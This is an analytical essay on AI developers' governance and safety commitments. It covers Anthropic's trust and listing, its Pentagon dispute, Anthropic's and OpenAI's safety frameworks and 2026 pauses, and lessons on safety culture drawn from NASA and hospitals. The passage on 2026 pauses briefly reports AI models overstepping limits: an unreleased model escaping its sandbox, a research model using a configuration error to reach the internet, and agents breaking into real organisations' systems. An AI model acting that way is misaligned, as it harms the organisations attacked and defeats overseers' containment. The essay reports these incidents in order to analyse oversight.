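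Going public also makes the company easier to watch. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that investors' questions could bring out a lot more information, and that this might matter as much as the formal structure. Shareholders can also sue much more easily, because Delaware's lower threshold for listed companies now applies. But investors will mostly ask about growth, and a shareholder who sues may want the company to be less cautious. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing and told The Irish Times that few of them asked about governance.

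### The dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest public test of Anthropic's willingness to give up business came in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense wanted the company to remove contract terms barring the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. An anonymous blog post, *the trust*, points out that the company hadn't rejected military work in general.

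The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by sanctioning Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* describes. The sanctions threatened more than one contract, because companies that work with the Pentagon also buy Anthropic's models. In August a federal court in northern California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

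Company law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg think Anthropic's structure helps explain its refusal. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that OpenAI can defend a controversial contract by saying the profits will fund its foundation's charitable work. Anthropic's trust doesn't exist to collect profits, so the company can't use that defence and has to judge the contract by whether it fits the mission of building AI safely. They think this strengthens Anthropic's focus on its mission but puts it at a disadvantage against competitors with more freedom.

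Their argument is plausible, but the refusal is better evidence about the founders than about the trust. There's no public sign that the trustees or the directors they elected forced the decision, and the same founders might well have refused at an ordinary company. The Pentagon also had no votes to use against them. The dispute didn't stop Anthropic from growing either. The figures in its prospectus imply that revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic took a real risk for its principles, but nobody has yet seen what it would do if sticking to them meant a long loss of growth.

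### How well does the structure protect the mission?

The best argument for the structure is that an outside investor can't buy control of Anthropic, which rules out the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales feared. Few large listed companies are so well protected. A bidder who bought every Class A share that the founders don't own would still have less than half the general votes and couldn't choose the trust's directors.

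Anthropic has also made a repeat of OpenAI's crisis less likely. The trust's three directors normally can't dismiss a chief executive without persuading someone the founders' committee accepted. That person's support would make the dismissal look less like a coup and might win over some of the staff. Trustees can make bad decisions too, so Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians who do too much is another reason to want this kind of restraint.

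The founders have some record of restraint. They limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly good at cybersecurity. They also chose not to build image and video generators, though this was probably a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because it left more computing power for other work. Underwood, who left the company, still expects it to choose safety over money when the two conflict.

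Critics can still worry, because much of the protection depends on the founders remaining trustworthy. The founders lead the business, elect three directors and are likely to control the committee with a say over a fourth. They also have a mission-based reason to move fast. According to thezvi, Anthropic presents AI that helps to build better AI as the core of its business plan in the prospectus, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. If the founders come to believe that a risky release is necessary to stay ahead, they can support it in good conscience. An independent check would be most useful in that situation, but the trust is not certain to prevail.

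The trust's independence is also limited because the company chose the first trustees, has to be consulted about new ones and supplies most of the trustees' information. Frazier describes giving five people this much responsibility as a gamble on their character. The founders' role in choosing the first trustees could have preserved the mission or made the trustees less willing to challenge the company.

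The structure also doesn't protect the board from a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, many of whom own shares, and they could threaten to leave if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive. They might instead side with the directors, since some employees have called for Anthropic to train new models more slowly. The directors can't know in advance how staff would react, and that uncertainty may deter them from acting.

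So the trust is a good defence against a takeover and could take the founders' place, but it's a weak way to overrule them. People who have confidence in the founders will see that as a sensible compromise, but the trust's formal majority should give little comfort to anyone else.

### Powers the trust has used

The trust has used its power to elect directors, but it was slow to use all of it. It chose Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, in 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later (Advanced Television, *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). According to TIME, the trust was due to have three seats from November 2024, yet Hastings, who joined in May 2025, was apparently only the second director it had chosen. The trustees may have been looking carefully for the right person, but for those months they had less influence than the rules allowed.

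The trustees have also used their right to choose new trustees. There is no known case of the trust removing a director or of the founders using an override against it. The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders in private, so outsiders might not know if their advice changed decisions or if the leaders ignored it.

Outsiders should now find out if the trust removes a director or if the seventh seat stays empty for months, because American securities rules generally require a listed company to report within four business days that a director has joined or left.

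## Do written safety commitments survive competition?

In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic each made a written safety promise that could have become expensive to keep. People who knew OpenAI's safety work say the company never kept its promise. Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026, before it had to pause. Yet both companies held back work later in 2026, OpenAI at least once because its own rules required it. Written commitments can apparently survive competition for a few weeks, but nobody has yet seen one survive a long and expensive pause.

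### A promise made before anyone knows its cost

A safety framework is mostly a set of conditional promises. If a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer promises to add certain safeguards before going further. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), models at that time did little more than chat, but by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves.

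A developer that writes a safety commitment in advance can't know when the danger will appear, what the safeguards will cost or how close its rivals will be. Writing the commitment early lets staff agree on it before they know whose product it will delay, but also makes it easy to promise too much.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer has promised to stop work on any model that crosses a danger threshold until the model has adequate safeguards. One of its models crosses the threshold, and the safeguards will take three months. The developer has no close rival, so most customers will wait, and pausing would cost it $300 million in lost revenue. It pauses, because breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion as some customers, staff and officials stopped trusting it.

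Now suppose a rival is a month behind with a similar model. Many customers would switch during the pause and some would never return, so pausing would cost $2.5 billion. Breaking the promise would still cost $1 billion. The model is just as dangerous, but a developer that compares only these two costs will release it.

If the developer sees the rival coming, it can soften the promise a year early, when nobody can point to a dangerous model that it released in breach. If the lost trust costs the business only $200 million, this is the best of its three options.

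Small fines hardly change the result. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). In the example, it would take 1,500 fines of that size to make breaking the promise as expensive as pausing.

Even a developer that cared only about safety might release the model if it believed the rival would soon release something just as dangerous. This reasoning can be correct, but a developer that only wanted to save the $2.5 billion would give the same argument.

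### OpenAI's 20% promise

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years. Compute, or computing power, was scarce, and every research team wanted it.

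Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It had an ordinary computing budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed these refusals and that Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team did publish some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

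Five of the sources said the team's chip shortages got worse after the board tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, and his sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team, which was less than a year old, and reassigning them.

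OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes was open to this argument in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may well achieve more working beside the people who build the models. That would justify closing the team, but not denying it the computing power while it existed.

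Even so, it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise as written. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get equal amounts of computing power each year or most of it in the fourth year. The four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not for this team alone, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

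The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total grew tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would equal about 2% of the new total. Because that share would shrink as the company grew, the promise should have been easier to keep, which makes the repeated refusals more telling. Kahn's account doesn't show that a particular rival's product caused any of the refusals, but each chip the team used was unavailable for building or running products.

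### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise was potentially much more expensive. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It described the safeguards for the nearer levels in detail but left those for later levels largely undefined. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did, but Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments.

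The policy did affect the company's work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that having to comply with the policy pushed it to build better programs, and that its example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. The company is judging its own policy, but its claims are modest and it admits that other parts of the plan failed.

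On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The first two promises in the table apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
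| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
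| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Competition is fiercest in the last situation, which Anthropic leaves out of its own list. There, the company has to explain itself rather than pause. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks from other developers' models, it must say so in a Risk Report, a public assessment that it promises every three to six months. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

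The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. But when the comparison with competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust a say when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest. The protection is limited, because the board must consult the trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its approval.

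Anthropic said it made the change partly because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer studies didn't clearly show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

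Anthropic's main argument resembles the one in the example. It wrote that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Like the developer in the example, Anthropic therefore softened its promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. It did so openly, although it could instead have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them.

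One objection is that every developer can make the same argument. If Anthropic goes ahead because OpenAI's models are already dangerous, and OpenAI goes ahead because Anthropic's are, neither ever pauses. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and how good its rivals' safeguards are, and it concedes it will often lack the information to know.

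These objections are strong, but they don't show that the old promise would have held. A company that expects to break a promise does better to say so in advance. But the public lost a clear standard. Before February, anyone could have accused Anthropic of a breach if it had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Now the accuser would first have to prove something about Anthropic's competitors. The terms may also keep changing, since a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

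### What stopped work in 2026?

The best example of a written rule delaying a model came on 7 August 2026. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Astra had played no part in the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the decision came less than four weeks after that attack, so we can't tell whether the rule would have been enough on its own.

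On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited both the Hugging Face attack and the Critical threshold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The attack probably mattered more than the company suggested, because much of the work during the pause went into securing its training environments.

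OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this training for longer and restarted it on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements (OpenAI's account of the path to Astra's release). The requirements also had a lasting effect, because new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

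An incident clearly caused the next pause. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

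The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as an example of the company holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This suggests some rule was involved, but OpenAI doesn't identify a threshold that the model crossed. It describes new requirements, including safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. It also says its safety committee "may" review such decisions, so it is unclear whether the committee reviewed this one.

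Anthropic held back less. Constantin reported that in mid-August the company saw no need to pause. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, so such incidents most likely prompted these steps. None of the conditions for delay in version 3.0 of its policy covers a case like this.

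Outside pressure may have contributed to any of these decisions. After the security incidents, US lawmakers were calling for measures against the risks of AI models. One proposal was an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But there is no sign that a government ordered a pause, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra.

Incidents therefore explain more of the restraint than written rules do. That is worrying for anyone hoping frameworks will prevent the first serious accident, because an incident can only prompt a pause after it has happened. Still, the Astra decision shows that a framework can matter once a company's leaders are alarmed. In that case, the framework gave them a recognised category for the danger and a public reason to slow down.

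OpenAI's August pause is also evidence against the view that no company can stop while its rivals carry on. But it was a mild test, because two weeks gave customers little time to switch and OpenAI released Astra in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 6 September that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. OpenAI would have less need to ask other labs to slow down if it could easily do so alone.

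### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a developer would score 54% overall if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion, which they called the "peer ceiling".

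| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Immature science can't be the main reason, since other industries have appointed risk officers and auditors for decades. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Many developers also didn't make clear who had the final say, and used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing, so they could keep their commitments without taking those steps.

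The scores measure only what developers wrote, so a company could score well and ignore its framework. All the researchers worked at SaferAI, Siméon Campos's nonprofit, and they based their criteria on an earlier proposal that he had led. A different group might have weighted the criteria differently, although the researchers published their reasons for every score. The ranking was also soon out of date, because Anthropic replaced its top-ranked framework about two months after the study appeared.

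### What makes a promise costly to break?

A company loses trust for breaking a promise only if other people can tell the promise was broken. The first requirement is therefore a trigger that outsiders can observe. OpenAI's 20% promise had a number but no agreed way to calculate it, and Anthropic's new terms depend on whether the company has a "significant lead". OpenAI also made an older promise in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead, as the Future of Life Institute describes, but people could argue indefinitely about which project qualifies.

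Uncertain test results make it harder to tell whether any trigger has been met. OpenAI partly avoided this problem in August by acting when it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic similarly added safeguards in doubtful cases. This kind of rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

The rule also needs to name a person or body to decide whether the company has met the condition. Nobody outside OpenAI knew who was responsible for giving Superalignment its chips, so several managers could refuse requests without any of them publicly breaking a promise. Anthropic's policy is better because it names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue. Requiring the trust to approve some reports is more useful, since the trustees lose nothing if a delay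 hurts the share price.

Outsiders also need enough access to check what the company says. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were safe. A full external review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed with four outside groups in November 2026. Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that pledge.

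On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, the Hindustan Times reported. He may mean it, but he didn't say what evidence would give him that confidence, who else would have to agree, or how an outsider could tell if he had moved ahead too soon. Anthropic could make the promise harder to break by publishing the tests a model must pass and letting an outside body report, before release, whether it passed.

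## What makes an organisation listen to its own warnings?

A good safety culture depends on who can stop the work as well as who can speak. A warning can fail because nobody dares to give it, or because the people who hear it don't see it as a reason to stop. OpenAI had the first problem in 2024, when staff who wouldn't promise to stay silent after leaving risked losing shares they had already earned. By 2026 Anthropic looked closer to having the second. One of its senior safety researchers said publicly that the company had no plan yet for keeping superhuman AI under control, and the company went on building more capable AI.

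### How NASA got used to a fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that cold weather could stop the seals working and advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

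Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, began studying the disaster because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, with managers knowingly taking risks to stay on schedule. She changed her mind after reading the original records. According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 book, she concluded that nobody had knowingly risked lives. Over several years, managers and engineers had come to believe that the fault was safe to fly with. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

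When engineers first found that gas had eroded one of the space shuttle's O-rings, they ran tests and thought they understood the cause, and the next flights went well. When the erosion came back, a second ring kept the gas in. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA then waived its requirements for the seals instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so one more oddity didn't stand out. Eventually people took the damage as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

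Each safe return seemed to confirm this, but it was weak evidence. The shuttle had made 24 successful flights before the disaster. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

By the eve of the Challenger launch, the engineers had to show that flying in the cold was dangerous, and they didn't have enough data. If NASA's managers had asked for proof that it was safe, the same lack of data would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

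According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the problem with the seals, so secrecy doesn't explain the disaster either. NASA held a four-level review before each flight that was open to all and deliberately adversarial, but the senior reviewers relied on the project teams' analysis and so approved the teams' conclusions. The safety staff got their money and authority from the agency they were checking and couldn't run independent tests. NASA stopped flying when a fault was clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its budget and schedule left no room for a long study of a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

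Afterwards the managers responsible moved to other jobs or retired early, and NASA reorganised its safety offices, but those offices still got their money from the programmes they oversaw. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, and seven more people died. NASA had grown used to foam strikes too. The official investigation found nearly the same organisational causes as before, although Vaughan worked on its staff, so its findings don't independently confirm hers. Still, the failure happened again 17 years later, after those managers had left their posts, so a few reckless managers are a poor explanation for it.

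AI developers could get used to AI agents escaping from test environments in the same way. OpenAI paused some of its training after escapes in the summer and in September 2026, so it was still treating them as alarming. That would be harder to keep up after a year of small escapes that hurt nobody.

### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer mistakes with drugs. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

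She instead found that units that rated their manager's coaching highly tended to have more detected errors, as Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* explains. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly. Rates of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days.

Edmondson suspected that the better units were reporting more errors rather than making more. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the survey or the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. Coaching also correlated much more strongly with errors that only staff reports had revealed (0.79) than with errors that also showed up in charts (0.31). People in the punitive units had good reason to keep quiet. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse who,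 after a mistake, felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

Eight units are too few for precise figures. Edmondson also couldn't count the errors nobody detected, so she couldn't tell whether the open units, which reported more errors, actually made fewer.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied teams at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is "safe for interpersonal risk taking", meaning that teammates won't embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. She surveyed 427 people in 51 teams and also asked managers who received each team's work to rate the team.

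Teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and talk about errors. The correlation between feeling safe and these learning behaviours was 0.80 when team members rated the behaviours themselves and 0.60 when managers outside the team did. The lower figure is better evidence, because a happy team may give itself high marks for everything. But all the teams worked for one company, where good performance meant satisfying customers, not preventing disasters.

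Edmondson's results are a reason not to rank AI developers by the number of incidents they report. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into real computer systems. A competitor that reported nothing might have had better safeguards or might not have looked for such incidents.

### Can a good culture prevent accidents?

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described the most extreme case they had seen, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that the steep formal hierarchy was surprisingly flexible in daily work, although they had expected salutes and formal orders. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could stop operations at once if he saw a danger,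 and his superiors wouldn't punish him for a false alarm.

The group saw something similar in air traffic control, where colleagues gathered behind a controller with heavy traffic to look for conflicts he might miss. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for anaesthesia safety, summarises the general finding that decisions moved down to the lowest level that could carry them out. These high-reliability organisations also trained constantly and used technology that changed slowly.

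The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good habits could be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that some technologies have two features that make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and those parts are so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Extra safety devices may make this worse by adding more interacting parts.

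Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear weapons. They had never exploded by accident, which suggested very high reliability, but Sagan found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that military officers had reasons to hide mistakes or explain them away, so their organisations learned less from near misses than the official record suggested.

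Sagan's evidence is a strong reason not to infer good safety from a clean record. The Berkeley group never claimed that accidents were impossible, though, and its work still usefully describes good practice. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies covered units such as flight operations, not whole organisations.

AI development resembles the systems Perrow described more than it resembles a carrier deck. Nobody fully understands how a large model works, and the technology changes too quickly for staff to perfect a routine over years. A frontier developer could still give its staff the sailor's authority to stop work. But a false alarm that halts a large training run could leave thousands of expensive chips idle for days, while one on a flight deck may delay a few aircraft for minutes. Managers would therefore be tempted to ask for more proof before stopping.

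### What AI company staff have warned about

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that his team had been short of computing power, that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Eleven days after his posts, OpenAI announced the board committee that later gained the power to halt releases. His resignation probably led OpenAI to form the committee sooner, but the company had also just begun training a new model, so it may have planned the committee anyway.

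That same week the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Within days Altman apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and it released most former staff from the promise. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

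In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The group warned of risks up to human extinction and complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They wanted companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those routes had failed. There is no public record of a frontier developer accepting all of these proposals, but California later made part of them law.

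*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, also came from inside the industry, but its signatories included company leaders such as Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories wrote that the industry, governments and society might need a way to gain time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the following weeks, but their security incidents explain those pauses better than the statement does.

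Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 because, he wrote on X, the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested that rival companies agree on how fast to go. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

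Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that one colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. In the plan, he called for the industry to slow down together and promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei had already signed the July statement, so he might have published something similar even if Coxon had stayed.

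OpenAI acted fastest on the warning about its exit agreements, which was also the easiest to act on. The complaint was specific, documents proved it, and fixing it didn't delay any models. Leike and Coxon wanted their employers to change priorities, which could have put those companies behind their competitors, and neither got the change. Staff can force a decision with serious consequences for the company if nearly all of them act together. OpenAI's staff did so in November 2023, but to bring back their chief executive rather than to change the company's priorities.

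Departures are weak evidence about a company's culture, since those who stay may disagree with those who leave. Some of Anthropic's staff presumably think it is careful enough, and others may share Coxon's fears but expect to do more good by staying. A company whose staff complain openly may also be healthier than one whose staff say nothing, as Edmondson's work on hospitals suggests. Before May 2024, outsiders could learn very little from the silence of OpenAI's former staff, because many of them had promised not to criticise the company.

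The public also hears far more about warnings that fail than about those that work, because a researcher whose manager listens has no reason to resign or write an open letter. OpenAI reportedly held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried, and other internal warnings may have worked without anyone outside finding out.

### Belief in the mission

Belief in a mission attracts people who take the danger seriously. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere when he left, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reporter.gr. Such staff may recognise a danger sooner and be more willing to lose money by delaying a product. A shared belief in the mission probably also made it easier for Anthropic's leaders to refuse the Pentagon.

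But the same belief can make a risky decision feel justified. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced in Turkish, Coxon said that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This is one man's impression after a few months at the company, but it fits Anthropic's own argument for staying at the front.

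Evidence of danger is a reason to slow down in most organisations, but it can become a reason to hurry for staff who accept Anthropic's argument. Suppose a tester reports that a new model is much better at hacking than anyone expected. Her manager could sincerely reply that rivals will soon have a model just as good, so the company needs to release this one and use the income to build defences. A more alarming report would make this argument sound stronger.

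NASA's staff took pride in always rising to the challenge, and Vaughan notes that this "can-do" attitude took resources away from safety work. Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from closeness because members of a close-knit group can become less willing to disagree. A company that hires people for their belief in its mission may have staff who discuss the dangers of AI freely but seldom question whether the company should be building it.

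### What can outsiders verify?

Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The company's website has long listed values such as putting the mission first and starting a "race to the top" on safety. These statements describe the culture the company wants. Its warning to investors that fast growth could damage that culture is more informative, because a company gains little by admitting this.

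Outsiders can see some of how an organisation treats its critics. Former employees can publish the agreements they signed, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's. Outsiders can also watch what happens to critics who stay. If Hubinger and the others who agreed with Coxon still have their jobs and influence in a year, that will be reasonable evidence that Anthropic tolerates public criticism, though not that it acts on it. Outsiders can't see how many warnings staff raise in private, or how often a manager changes a plan because of one.

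An independent body could better measure whether staff feel able to speak up by surveying them anonymously and publishing the results. Edmondson's questionnaire already contains suitable statements, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". The results would need to cover each team separately, because an average for the whole company would hide differences between teams. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences she found were local and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. Similarly, a developer's safety researchers might speak freely while the engineers rushing to finish a product don't.

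### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues explain that these laws were little help to the people behind the 2024 letter, because most of what they feared wasn't illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law.

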